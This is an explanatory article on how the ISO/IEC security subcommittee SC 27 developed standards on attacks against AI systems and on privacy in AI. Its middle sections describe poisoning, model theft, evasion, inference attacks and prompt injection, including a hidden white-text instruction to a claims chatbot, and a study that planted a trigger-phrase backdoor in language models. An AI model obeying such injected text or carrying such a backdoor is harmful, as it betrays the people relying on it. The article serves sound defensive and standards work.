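# ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 and the development of AI security standards

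## 1990–2023: the security committee, the AI committee and who writes what

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 is the international subcommittee for information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. It is one of the subcommittees of JTC 1, the joint technical committee for information technology of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom. They send experts to write the texts, and they vote on the results.

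SC 27 is best known for ISO/IEC 27001, which sets out how an organisation should manage information security. An organisation that already runs its security on SC 27's standards tends to look there first when it has to protect an AI system. AI brings threats that the older standards were not written to address: an attacker can manipulate training data, copy a model by querying it repeatedly, or work out from its answers whose records it was trained on. SC 27 published ISO/IEC 27090, on attacks against AI systems, in October 2026, and ISO/IEC 27091, on privacy in AI systems, had reached its final draft that July. But JTC 1 gave responsibility for AI to a different subcommittee, SC 42, in 2017, and that split explains much about SC 27's AI standards.

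### Origins and working groups

SC 27 grew out of a working party that ISO's Technical Committee 97 set up in the early 1980s, whose only members were Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the committee history from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), a subcommittee, SC 20, followed, with separate groups for secret-key and public-key cryptography. SC 20 closed in 1989. A JTC 1 plenary in Paris created SC 27 in 1990 to continue the cryptography work and to add a new subject, criteria for evaluating the security of products, though ISO gives 1989 as the creation date on its page for SC 27.

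The management standards that made SC 27 well known became prominent later. Around 2000, the first working group passed its cryptography work to the second to concentrate on information security management and the ISO/IEC 27001 family. SC 27 added two more groups in 2006. It began with 18 P-members, the national bodies that take part in the work and must vote on drafts. In August 2026 it had 55 P-members, 39 observers, 257 publications and 69 standards in development.

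Its five working groups divide the field as follows, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *SC 27 Business Plan 2022* (2022):

- WG 1 looks after ISO/IEC 27001, the guides that support it and the rules for the bodies that audit and certify organisations.
- WG 2 writes standards for cryptography: encryption, digital signatures, hash functions, key management. Its newer projects include methods for computing on data that the computing party cannot read.
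- WG 3 covers the evaluation and testing of products. Its central text is ISO/IEC 15408, the criteria by which laboratories judge whether a product has the security its maker claims.
- WG 4 deals with security controls and services, from incident handling and suppliers to cloud computing. A control, in this vocabulary, is any measure that reduces a risk. In 2022 the group reported a growing stream of proposals on AI and big data.
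- WG 5 handles identity management and privacy. It produced SC 27's first AI document and later took on ISO/IEC 27091.

WG 3 is also interested in AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 39th SC27 Plenary Apr 2024* (2024) include a preliminary item on the evaluation of AI-based technology, with editors from the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Norway.

### How a standard comes about

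In Part 1 of their Directives, the rulebook for all their committees, ISO/IEC (2026) set out seven stages.

1. **Preliminary work item.** This stage is optional. A committee uses it to study a subject that may not be ripe yet. If the item has not moved on after 24 months, it drops off the programme automatically.
2. **New work item proposal.** Somebody, often a national body or another committee, proposes a text and a project leader. The P-members vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 27 at least five of the approving countries must also commit experts to the work.
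3. **Working draft.** The experts write. Their national bodies appoint them, but they act in a personal capacity and do not speak for their countries.
4. **Committee draft (CD).** National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. It does not mean unanimity.
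5. **Draft international standard (DIS).** All national bodies get 12 weeks to vote and comment.
6. **Final draft international standard (FDIS).** They get six more weeks to vote, and nobody can make technical changes any longer. A DIS that passes and needs no technical changes skips this stage.
7. **Publication**, within six weeks.

A project is cancelled automatically if it has not reached the FDIS stage after 36 months, though the committee can obtain one extension of up to a year. The plan for revising ISO/IEC 27003, a guide to ISO/IEC 27001, gives an idea of the normal pace. In April 2024 SC 27 scheduled a first working draft for that July, a CD for May 2025, a DIS for May 2026 and publication for May 2027. Three years is tolerable for advice on running a management system but a long time in machine learning.

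A DIS or FDIS passes if at least two-thirds of the votes that P-members cast are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Suppose 40 P-members vote yes or no and nobody else votes. The first condition requires at least 27 approvals, but the second allows at most 10 objections, so the draft needs at least 30 approvals to pass.

The count excludes abstentions and objections that come without technical comments. A draft with 28 votes in favour and 12 against fails, because objections make up 30 per cent of the count. If three of the 12 objectors gave no technical comments, the count becomes 28 to 9, objections fall to 24 per cent and the draft passes.

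According to ISO, all its full members may vote on a DIS, including countries outside the committee. Their objections count towards the one-quarter limit even if they took no part in the drafting. If P-members supported a draft by 32 to 8, ten objections from outside would bring the total to 18 out of 50, or 36 per cent, and defeat it. Editors therefore have good reason to settle objections early, and some reason to prefer wording that few countries will oppose.

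Requirements standards and guidance standards go through the same ballot. A requirements standard states what an organisation *shall* do, so that an auditor can check whether it has done it. A guidance standard explains and recommends, typically with the word *should*, and nobody can be certified against it. ISO/IEC 27001 is a requirements standard, while ISO/IEC 27002, its companion on security controls, and the new ISO/IEC 27090 give guidance. A technical report (TR) ranks below both. It may contain information but no requirements or recommendations, and its approval needs only a simple majority of the P-members voting.

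### SC 42 and an untidy border

JTC 1 decided to create a subcommittee for AI at its 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. The committee's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) defines its scope as AI standardisation, which includes serving as the focus of JTC 1's AI programme and guiding other committees that develop AI applications. SC 42's working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods. They have produced the basic vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), a description of the AI life cycle (ISO/IEC 5338), guidance on AI risk (ISO/IEC 23894) and the AI management standard (ISO/IEC 42001). By September 2024, SC 42 had 32 publications and 44 active projects.

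In practice, SC 42 writes standards on AI in general, while SC 27 writes those on AI security and privacy. Their formal scopes overlap because SC 27's covers the protection of information and information technology and SC 42's covers AI, so a standard on protecting an AI system fits both. SC 27 acknowledged in its 2022 business plan that many AI standards contain security and privacy components, and it called for close cooperation.

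That cooperation runs mainly through liaison, which lets another committee or an outside body see drafts and comment on them but not vote. ISO lists SC 27 and SC 42 as liaisons of each other. SC 42 also set up an ad hoc group for working with SC 27 in October 2019, and meeting records show that it renewed the group repeatedly up to 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The 2024 business plan describes the relationship as an "enhanced liaison".

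SC 27 and SC 42 have no joint working group with each other. SC 42 has joint groups with the committees for software testing, health informatics, functional safety and natural language processing, among others, and SC 27 has them for blockchain and biometrics. In a joint working group, both committees review the committee draft, both must agree before it goes to the DIS ballot, and both must approve any change of scope. A liaison representative may attend meetings and submit comments, but only to give the home committee's view on matters within its competence. SC 42 can therefore tell SC 27 that a draft on AI security misuses an AI term, but SC 27 can proceed without SC 42's agreement.

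The division between the two committees is less sharp than it sounds, because many of the same people and countries take part in both. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all supply officers to both committees. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists Lenora Zimmerman, the American editor of ISO/IEC 27091, as the committee's proposed representative to a film and television engineering society. Srinivas Poosarla of India co-edits several SC 27 privacy projects. At the same plenary, SC 42 backed Poosarla as editor of a proposed specification on de-identifying data for machine learning, which means altering the data so that records can no longer readily be tied to people.

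The proposal shows how loosely the work is divided between SC 27 and SC 42. SC 27 already had a general framework for de-identification, ISO/IEC 27559, and one could argue that a specification for training data belonged next to it. SC 42 planned to put the work in its own data group. The United States objected to launching the ballot, Brazil abstained, and everyone else agreed.

SC 27 tries to keep other committees out of its field, with mixed success. In April 2024 it instructed its chair to oppose a new subcommittee on privacy by design for consumer products, arguing that this would fragment privacy work and stretch the same experts across more meetings. The United States, New Zealand and Ireland disapproved of that position. ISO now lists SC 44, "Consumer protection in the field of privacy by design", among the committees in liaison with SC 27.

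### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 side by side

An older worry was the spread of management system standards, which specify how an organisation must set policy, assess risk, act, audit itself and improve. In the 2022 business plan, WG 1 warned against their "unnecessary proliferation" and wanted JTC 1 and SC 27 to endorse only ISO/IEC 27001 for security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. Its example was sector-specific standards, and it did not mention AI. But SC 42 had approved its project plan for an AI management system in October 2020, and the resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023.

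The two standards fit together better than the warning might suggest, because ISO gives its management system standards a common framework, the harmonised structure. ISO sells the full texts. The right-hand column below follows *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, in which Davies goes through ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause for privacy professionals.

| Part | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
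|---|---|---|
| Clause 4, context | Scope of the security system; who has an interest in it | The same for AI, plus the organisation's role, such as provider or user |
| Clause 5, leadership | Security policy and responsibilities | AI policy and responsibilities |
| Clause 6, planning | Assess and treat information security risks | Assess and treat AI risks; define a process for impact assessment |
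| Clause 7, support | Resources, competence, awareness, communication | The same, for people who work with AI |
| Clause 8, operation | Carry out the risk work and document it | The same, plus the impact assessments |
| Clause 9, performance evaluation | Monitoring, internal audit, management review | The same |
| Clause 10, improvement | Corrective action and continual improvement | The same |
| Annex of controls | 93 controls: organisational, people, physical and technological | Nine areas, among them data, life cycle, impacts, suppliers and customers |
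| Statement of applicability | Justifies including or excluding each control | The same |

Neither standard requires an organisation to adopt every control in the annex. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses the controls it needs, compares its choice with the annex and explains each inclusion and omission in a statement of applicability. An auditor can then check both the organisation's reasoning and its practice. Certification therefore shows that the organisation has a working system for managing risk, with controls suited to its risks, but not that an AI model has passed a technical test.

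The main addition in ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI system impact assessment. In a risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation considers what would happen if its information leaked, changed or became unavailable. The impact assessment focuses on people outside the organisation and covers how developing or using the system could affect individuals and society. It must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Davies compares it to the privacy impact assessments that many organisations already perform and suggests combining the two.

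ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the details of security to ISO/IEC 27001. None of the nine control areas Davies describes covers encryption, access rights or the physical protection of servers. Davies finds the standard "light on detail" in general, which suits organisations with their own frameworks but disappoints those that hoped for a complete template.

An insurer that trains a model on old claims might leave a copy of the training set on an open server. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the insurer includes the data and its storage in the scope of its information security management system, estimates the likelihood and harm of a leak, and decides how to treat the risk. Its statement of applicability would probably include controls on access, encryption, logging and data leakage. Internal auditors check that staff apply them. If the data still leaks, the insurer handles the incident, looks for the cause and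 corrects it.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the same insurer documents which data the model uses, where the data came from and how staff prepared it. These records help with security because a company cannot protect a copy it does not know about. In the impact assessment, the insurer then considers how exposure of claimants' injuries or debts would affect them, and whether some groups would suffer more than others. If an outside firm labels the data, the insurer has to settle who is responsible for what. It also needs a plan for telling the people affected about an incident. It still uses ISO/IEC 27001 for securing the server.

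The leak can also happen without anyone copying the file. An outsider can question the finished model and work out from its answers that a certain person's claim was in the training data, an attack known as membership inference. Access control on the storage does not prevent this. Both standards would require the insurer to deal with the risk once it had been identified, but neither has a control designed for it. ISO/IEC 27090 and ISO/IEC 27091 are intended to address this kind of problem.

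### The first AI document, TR 27563

SC 27 first approached AI by studying examples of its use. SC 42 had collected descriptions of AI applications from many industries in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24030, and SC 27's privacy group examined them for security and privacy issues. ISO/IEC published the result on 25 May 2023 as TR 27563, *Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases*. A draft from the previous year had a vaguer title that referred to the "impact" of security and privacy in AI.

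The official scope statement sets out a six-part method. An assessor first makes an overall judgement of the AI system's security and privacy, then considers the concerns, the risks, the controls that could reduce them, the assurance (the grounds for believing that the controls work) and the plans for security and privacy. This is the ordinary risk management that SC 27 had practised for decades, applied to an AI system instead of a database or a network.

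The report analyses security and privacy separately because a system can have a problem with one and not the other, and an assessor who gave a single mark for both could miss either problem. For example, someone who tampers with a hospital's X-rays so that the model reading them misses a tumour has broken the system's security, perhaps without learning anything about any patient. A hospital that keeps its X-rays perfectly secure but trains a commercial product on them without permission has a privacy problem.

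TR 27563 is a technical report, so it is not binding and is not allowed to contain recommendations, despite the words "best practices" in its title. It was also soon out of date. In April 2024, eleven months after it appeared, SC 42 published a second edition of TR 24030 with more than 185 use cases, so SC 27's assessments refer to an earlier collection.

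## 2022–2026: writing ISO/IEC 27090, the standard on attacks against AI systems

WG 4, the SC 27 group for security controls and services, took on the task of recommending remedies, which TR 27563 could not do. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Overview of SC 27 Structure, Members and Work Programme* (2022) includes the forerunner of ISO/IEC 27090, a preliminary item on "security threats and failures in artificial intelligence". The item's proposers wanted to describe how AI systems fail under attack, trace the failures to threats and weaknesses, and identify measures that would help.

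### From "failures" to "compromises"

ISO/IEC began the full project on 15 September 2022. The vote on the committee draft (CD) closed on 21 March 2024, according to ISO/IEC, and ISO/IEC (2025) issued the draft international standard (DIS) in April 2025. Voting on the DIS ended on 10 July. ISO/IEC registered the final draft (FDIS) on 12 March 2026 and published the standard on 14 October. The project took 42 months to reach the FDIS stage, which exceeded the 36-month limit, so SC 27 presumably obtained an extension.

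The title changed during drafting. The CD title still referred to "threats and failures". The DIS title mentioned only "threats", although ISO/IEC (2025) left "failures" in the abstract. By September 2025 the title said "threats and compromises". The title of the FDIS that ISO/IEC (2026) put on sale in June also omitted the opening words "Guidance for", but ISO's abstract still describes the contents as guidance.

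The word "failures" was confusing because a model can also fail from a bug or a power cut, and the proposers had meant only failures caused by attacks. In the 2025 version of its web page *ISO/IEC 27090*, the security consultancy IsecT asked whether "security failures" were vulnerabilities, control failures, events, incidents or compromises. The editors settled on compromises, the results of successful attacks. Accidents had never really been in the standard, so the new title did not remove them.

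A change to the scope statement probably matters more. ISO/IEC (2026) now limit the document to threats and compromises "specific to" AI systems. Flooding a company's website with traffic therefore falls under SC 27's older standards, even if the site runs a chatbot.

### A page for each attack

The October 2026 version of IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* gives the structure of the published standard:

- Clause 5 applies information security to AI.
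- Clause 6 describes the types of compromise.
- Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with the threats and with one another.
- Annex A maps attacks to stages of the AI life cycle and to assets, the things worth protecting.
- Annex B deals with AI-specific versions of conventional attacks.
- Annex C deals with federated machine learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

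Interactions between defences and attacks deserve attention because a measure that protects confidentiality can make poisoning harder to detect. In federated learning, for example, ten hospitals can train a model together while each keeps its own records. A thief then cannot steal all the records from one place, but nobody can inspect them all for tampering either.

The standard covers at least a dozen attacks, with about a page on each describing the attack, its possible consequences and how to detect and mitigate it. That is enough for a security manager to learn that an attack exists and what kinds of defence to ask about, but an engineer building the defence will need more. The standard contains more than 100 references to other standards, guidance and academic studies, according to *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) by the consultancy IsecT.

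### How the attacks work

Two definitions from the 2025 DIS, those of data poisoning and model theft, are public because CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on AI security, includes them with small changes and cites the DIS as their source. SC 27 may also have changed them before publication.

The European version defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker "manipulates data used to train the model". The definition also covers data that a system looks up while answering. Suppose an insurer trains a model on old claims to decide which new ones to pay. Fraudsters could file hundreds of small, honest-looking claims through one garage, so that the model learns to trust the garage's invoices, and then submit a large false one. The ISO draft defined poisoning as manipulating data "to affect" the system's behaviour, while the European version uses "affecting", which,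 read strictly, excludes attempts that don't change the behaviour.

Model theft means copying a model, or enough of it to be useful. The attacker may have direct access to the files or repeatedly submit inputs and observe the outputs. Without breaking into a server, a rival could send the insurer's online service thousands of invented claims, record the decisions and train a second model to reproduce them.

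ISO/IEC 27090 may define evasion and prompt injection differently from CEN-CENELEC, which do not credit their definitions to it. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input without changing the model. A claimant might alter a few pixels in a photograph of a dented car so that the model classifies the damage as severe, while a person would not notice the change. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which pixels most affect its output. Without a copy, the attacker can try many variations and keep those that move the output closer to the desired result.

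Membership inference exploits models' tendency to be more confident about records in their training data. The attacker enters a real person's details and then those of similar invented people. If the model is markedly more confident about the real person, the attacker infers that the person's record was in the training data. Model inversion tries to reconstruct the data itself. With a face recognition model, an attacker can start from a blank image and adjust it until the model is confident that it shows a certain person. The result may resemble that person's training photographs. ISO/IEC 27091 covers both attacks from a privacy perspective.

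Prompt injection became prominent with large language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text and cannot always tell the two apart. An attacker can type an instruction into the system (direct injection) or hide it in something the system will read later (indirect injection). For example, if an insurer uses a chatbot to summarise letters, a claimant could add a line in white type telling the chatbot to recommend payment.

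The danger in output injection is what another program does with the model's answer. The claimant's hidden line might make the chatbot put code in its summary. If the claims department's software displays the summary without checking it, an employee's browser could run the code. Programmers have long known to prevent this by treating text from outside as untrusted, but they may forget to do so when the text comes from their own company's model.

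### Data poisoning as a worked illustration

An experiment from October 2025 can illustrate the four-part pattern, though neither it nor the measures below come from the standard. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

The researchers mixed specially made documents into the training text. Each began as an ordinary document, continued with a short trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The models learned to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, which is a simple backdoor. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training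 text.

The backdoor only made the model produce nonsense, which is easy to measure and fairly harmless. In a working product, an attacker who knew the trigger phrase could disable the service at will. A backdoor that made a model approve false claims would do more damage, but the main experiments did not include one.

Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to find the backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A developer can search the training data for rare phrases that recur before strange text, or test the finished model with suspicious phrases. Both are difficult when the developer does not know what to look for and the bad documents are mixed in with many millions of good ones.

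To mitigate the attack, the developer can record where data came from, limit who can change it, filter it before training and keep an earlier, clean version of the model to return to. The experiment also shows that limiting unchecked sources to less than 0.1 per cent of the training text doesn't make them safe. For the largest model, that limit would allow about 260 million tokens, some 600 times as many as the attack needed.

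### Material from OWASP

Some of the standard's content came from outside the national bodies. OWASP, a software security non-profit, runs the AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI threats and controls that volunteers write in the open. The Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, says it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 through a liaison arrangement.

It is hard to tell how much of this survived. The whole DIS had 46 pages (ISO/IEC, 2025), so the editors must have condensed or dropped much of the material. The AI Exchange and the standard cover many of the same attacks, but so does most writing on AI security, so the overlap does not show who wrote a given passage. IsecT do not mention OWASP in their account of the published text.

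How long a liaison can influence a draft also depends on its category. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 explained in *LS to CCUF March 2025* (2025), a letter to a forum for users of security evaluation standards, that a "category C" liaison can contribute to a working group's drafts but needs a national body to submit its comments on a CD, DIS or FDIS.

### Criticisms and replies

The standard took four years and one month, which is a long time in AI. Singapore's Information Technology Standards Committee published *TR 99:2021*, 21 pages of guidance for managers on AI security threats, in 2021, before SC 27 had opened its project. However, that document concentrates on the design stage and did not have to satisfy dozens of countries. IsecT's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post from June 2026, complains about ISO's "sausage machine" but concedes that standardising anything in a field that changes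 daily is extremely difficult.

The delay matters less for some attacks than for others. Researchers had described poisoning, evasion and membership inference well before 2022, and the basic ideas still hold. Prompt injection was newer. The programmer Simon Willison gave it that name on 12 September 2022, three days before the project began, but it still got into the standard. IsecT did not include it among their examples of threats in the 2025 draft, but they list it for the published version. Drafters can therefore add a new attack if it appears early enough, but anything researchers learned after the text reached the FDIS stage in March 2026 will have to wait for a revision.

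IsecT also object that the standard largely disregards insider threats, harm to anyone other than the system's owner, and accidents such as design flaws, bugs and power problems. It does not cover criminals who use AI to learn new methods, or the use of AI for defence. IsecT add that it does not specifically cover the severe risks that more than 200 experts assessed in a recent MIT study.

An organisation can deal with accidents such as power cuts and software bugs under ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO says in its abstract for ISO/IEC 27090 that established security practices remain essential. ISO/IEC 27090 also partly covers insiders, because an employee who poisons a training set is carrying out an attack it describes, and several of the same defences apply. But employees often have access that outsiders lack, and a company that plans only for outside attackers may trust its own staff too much.

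The objection about outsiders is stronger. If a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent letters, the recipients may lose their savings while the model's owner loses nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment that should reveal such harm, but an organisation that buys only ISO/IEC 27090 will not get much help with it. SC 27 could fairly reply that misuse is a different subject from attacks on AI systems, and that one document need not cover both. Even so, the broad term "cybersecurity" in the standard's title may lead buyers to expect more.

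A smaller complaint from IsecT is that the emphasis on detection might suggest that controls only work against attacks someone has noticed. Some controls work without detection, such as a limit on queries per customer, which slows down model theft even when nobody notices it.

In Germany, the FDIS cost at least 233.60 euros, according to ISO/IEC, compared with 74.40 euros for the DIS a year earlier. The price will hardly matter to a large company, but it might to a small developer, especially since OWASP's guide is free. Standards bodies usually defend charging by saying that sales fund their work and make them less dependent on sponsors.

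Some SC 27 documents are free. In 2022, the committee's overview listed its basic privacy framework, ISO/IEC 29100, among them. The committee cannot decide alone which documents are free. In 2024, its working group WG 3 asked ISO's Central Secretariat to publish a technical report on product evaluation free of charge, and in March 2025 WG 3 reported that SC 27 had received no response.

The last criticism is about who writes the text. Experts formally act in a personal capacity, but somebody has to pay for their time. SC 27 describes them as coming from the industrial, technical and business sectors that use security standards. Travel adds to the cost. WG 3 met in Fairfax, Kunming and Nuremberg between March 2025 and March 2026. Experts can often join online, and the group planned its autumn 2026 meeting to be virtual, which should help universities and charities take part.

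In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that a country's influence in ISO and IEC depends heavily on how well its own standards system gathers domestic interests and brings them into the international work early. On their account, this tended to favour European firms over American ones, so formal equality between countries does not guarantee equal influence.

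*An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck Block Cipher Families* (2021), by the cryptographers Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, describes a dispute in SC 27's cryptography group. The US National Security Agency had designed the two ciphers and wanted them in an ISO/IEC standard. The agency was a powerful employer and kept its proposal alive for years, but experts from other countries distrusted the agency and found its explanation of the design inadequate. Their opposition led the group to abandon the project in 2018.

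This does not show that any company shaped ISO/IEC 27090 to serve its own interests. But ISO standards do not name their authors, so a buyer cannot easily check who employed them.

### From guidance to evaluation

ISO/IEC 27090 is a guidance standard, so organizations cannot be certified against it. An insurer, for example, can use it to identify risks for its ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment, but customers could not tell from the certificate for its management system how well its claims model resists poisoning or evasion.

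WG 3, the product evaluation group, is working on that problem under its April 2024 preliminary item, number 25240. It is studying how to apply or extend its ISO/IEC 15408 criteria and the accompanying evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045, to AI.

The work soon appeared to overlap with a proposal on trustworthy AI that SC 42 had received. The convenor of SC 42's first working group came to the Fairfax meeting in March 2025 and helped settle the matter. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 kept to security and regarded functional safety and legal compliance, both part of SC 42's original proposal, as outside its scope.

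According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), the preliminary item will continue as an "incubator" for other projects. It has produced two so far. ISO/IEC 25959, at the working draft stage in March 2026, adapts a method that smartcard evaluators already use to score attacks by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment they require. An evasion attack that needs a full copy of the model would normally rate as harder than one that works through a public website. The project is mainly for image recognition, in uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance.

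ISO/IEC 26160 is broader. According to its abstract, it will include notes on how evaluators should apply existing assurance requirements and methods to AI, and the project will also consider new requirements for the security functions of AI products. The ballot on the proposal closed on 16 November 2025, and ISO has since registered the project in SC 27's work programme. Under the normal 36-month limit, its final draft would be due around the end of 2028.

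## 2023–2026: ISO/IEC 27091 and the protection of personal data in AI systems

SC 27's privacy group, WG 5, is writing ISO/IEC 27091 to help organisations deal with both attacks that expose personal data in AI systems and their own mishandling of that data. ISO calls such data personally identifiable information (PII). The standard's abstract describes guidance for identifying privacy risks throughout an AI system's life cycle, evaluating their consequences and treating them. Like ISO/IEC 27090, it is a guidance standard, and it applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI.

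### What the draft contains

The draft international standard (DIS) has 31 pages. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091* (2025) gives its structure:

- Clause 5 sets out a framework for analysing privacy risks.
- Clause 6 covers threats to the privacy of AI models, with general advice on controls.
- Clause 7 applies privacy engineering, the practice of designing privacy into a system, to the AI life cycle.
- Annex A adds material for the privacy analysis.
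- Annex B provides a template for describing a use case.

The framework in clause 5 follows the usual steps of risk management. Suppose an insurer wants to train a chatbot on old claims letters. The insurer first identifies what could go wrong, such as the chatbot repeating one claimant's diagnosis to another. It then analyses how likely this is and how much it would hurt the claimant, and evaluates the result against the level of risk it has decided to accept. Finally, it treats the risk, perhaps by removing names and diagnoses from the letters or by not using them at all.

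Clause 6 includes training data extraction, as well as membership inference and model inversion, which ISO/IEC 27090 also addresses. In an extraction attack, someone gets a model to reproduce text from its training data, for example by typing the opening of a letter and letting the model continue. The clause also includes poisoning. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* (2022) that an attacker who plants data in a training set can make the model leak more about other people's records.

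The clause also covers insiders, whom IsecT thought ISO/IEC 27090 largely left out. An employee with access to the training data can read personal data in it directly, without an inference attack. The suggested controls include access limits, input and output filters, anonymisation, and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

In *ISO/IEC 27091 AI privacy DIS* (2025), IsecT find the draft useful on how AI can support privacy, for example by managing consent or detecting violations, but call its perspective "rather academic and constrained". They say it largely omits the decision whether to build or use an AI system. They also say they only skimmed the draft, so their list of omissions should be read with some caution.

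Their most practical objection concerns people who withdraw consent after a company has trained a model on their data. The company can quickly delete a claimant's letter from its files, but the letter has already influenced the model. Removing that influence reliably may mean retraining the model without the letter. SC 27 has a separate standard on deleting PII, ISO/IEC 27555, and a revision was out for its DIS vote in mid-2026, according to ISO. A deletion schedule for databases would not by itself remove the letter's influence from the model.

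### A slipping timetable

Work on ISO/IEC 27091 began on 3 February 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2025). In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 planned a Draft International Standard (DIS) for 1 May 2025 and publication for 1 May 2026, both about three months after the project's formal limits. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024) extended those limits by nine months, to November 2025 and November 2026. The only explanation given was "unforeseen circumstances, now resolved".

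The ISO/IEC (2025) draft is dated December 2025, seven months later than the April plan. Voting closed in late February 2026, and ISO/IEC registered the final draft (FDIS) on 13 July. The project had taken 41 months to reach that stage, almost exactly as long as ISO/IEC 27090. ISO/IEC do not appear to have published the standard by early December 2026, although the extended deadline was 3 November.

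### De-identification and k-anonymity

Advice to anonymise data is of little use without methods for doing it, and SC 27 had standardised the vocabulary for those methods years earlier. ISO/IEC 20889, from 2018, classifies techniques for de-identification. Going by its table of contents, the main families are:

- statistical tools, such as publishing a sample or totals instead of the full data;
- cryptographic tools, such as encrypting identifiers;
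- suppression, which removes values or whole records;
- pseudonymisation;
- generalisation, which replaces an exact age with a range, for example;
- randomisation, which adds noise or swaps values between records;
- synthetic data, which are artificial records with statistical patterns similar to the real ones.

The standard also describes formal models for measuring privacy, including k-anonymity and differential privacy. SC 27 confirmed it unchanged for another five years in April 2024, so its classification still predates the spread of large language models.

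ISO/IEC 27559, from 2022, puts the techniques into a procedure. An organisation first assesses the context: who will receive the data, what else they know and why they might try to identify someone. This matters because a table that is acceptable to share in a locked research room can be far too risky to publish on a public website. The organisation then examines the data, estimates how identifiable people are, and reduces the risk if necessary. It also has to monitor the risk after release, because people in the data set may become identifiable when somebody publishes another one that matches it.

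A table is k-anonymous if every combination of values in it for the attributes an outsider might know, such as age and postcode, occurs in at least k records. For k = 5, the insurer replaces exact ages with ten-year bands and shortens the postcodes until every combination covers at least five claims. A neighbour who knows that Anna is 43, where she lives and that she made a claim will find at least five candidates. If the neighbour knows nothing else, the chance of picking Anna's record is at most one in five.

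This does not necessarily keep Anna's injury secret. If four of the five records show a back injury, the neighbour can be 80 per cent confident that Anna has one, and if all five do, the neighbour knows she does. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires each group to contain several different values of the sensitive attribute. The neighbour can also use outside knowledge. If the table includes accident dates and the neighbour remembers the day of the crash, they can sometimes narrow the five candidates to one.

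Wider bands protect better but remove detail, so a model trained on the banded data cannot learn any difference between drivers aged 40 and 49. The method also suits tables better than letters or chat logs, because free text has no fixed columns to generalise and one unusual detail may identify the writer.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes no assumption about what an attacker already knows. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). It is a property of a procedure, such as computing a total or training a model, and not of a data set. The procedure must involve chance, and adding or removing any one record may change the probability of any result only slightly. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set of results S,

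Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits what an attacker can learn. An attacker who thinks it equally likely that Anna's record was or was not in the data starts with odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result multiplies these odds by the ratio of the result's probability with her record to its probability without it, which is at most e^ε. The odds can therefore rise to at most e^ε to 1, a confidence of e^ε/(1+e^ε). An attacker who starts out only 1 per cent confident ends up below this limit.

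| ε | Highest confidence, starting at 50% | Highest confidence, starting at 1% | Average error in a published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% | 10 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 0.125 |

At ε = 8, the differential privacy guarantee rules out almost nothing. Real attacks may be much less successful than the guarantee allows, but that extra protection comes from the practical difficulty of the attacks, not from the mathematics. Buyers learn very little from a supplier's claim of "differential privacy" unless the supplier also gives ε.

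The last column shows the loss of accuracy in the simplest case, in which the insurer publishes the number of back injuries and protects privacy by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, the standard choice for counts. An average error of 10 is negligible in a national total of 40,000 but makes a village total of three useless.

Training a model works on the same principle. At each step, the developer calculates how each example would change the model, caps the size of each change, sums the capped changes and adds noise to the total. No single example then has a clearly detectable effect on the model. But the noise also obscures rare facts that the developer wanted the model to learn.

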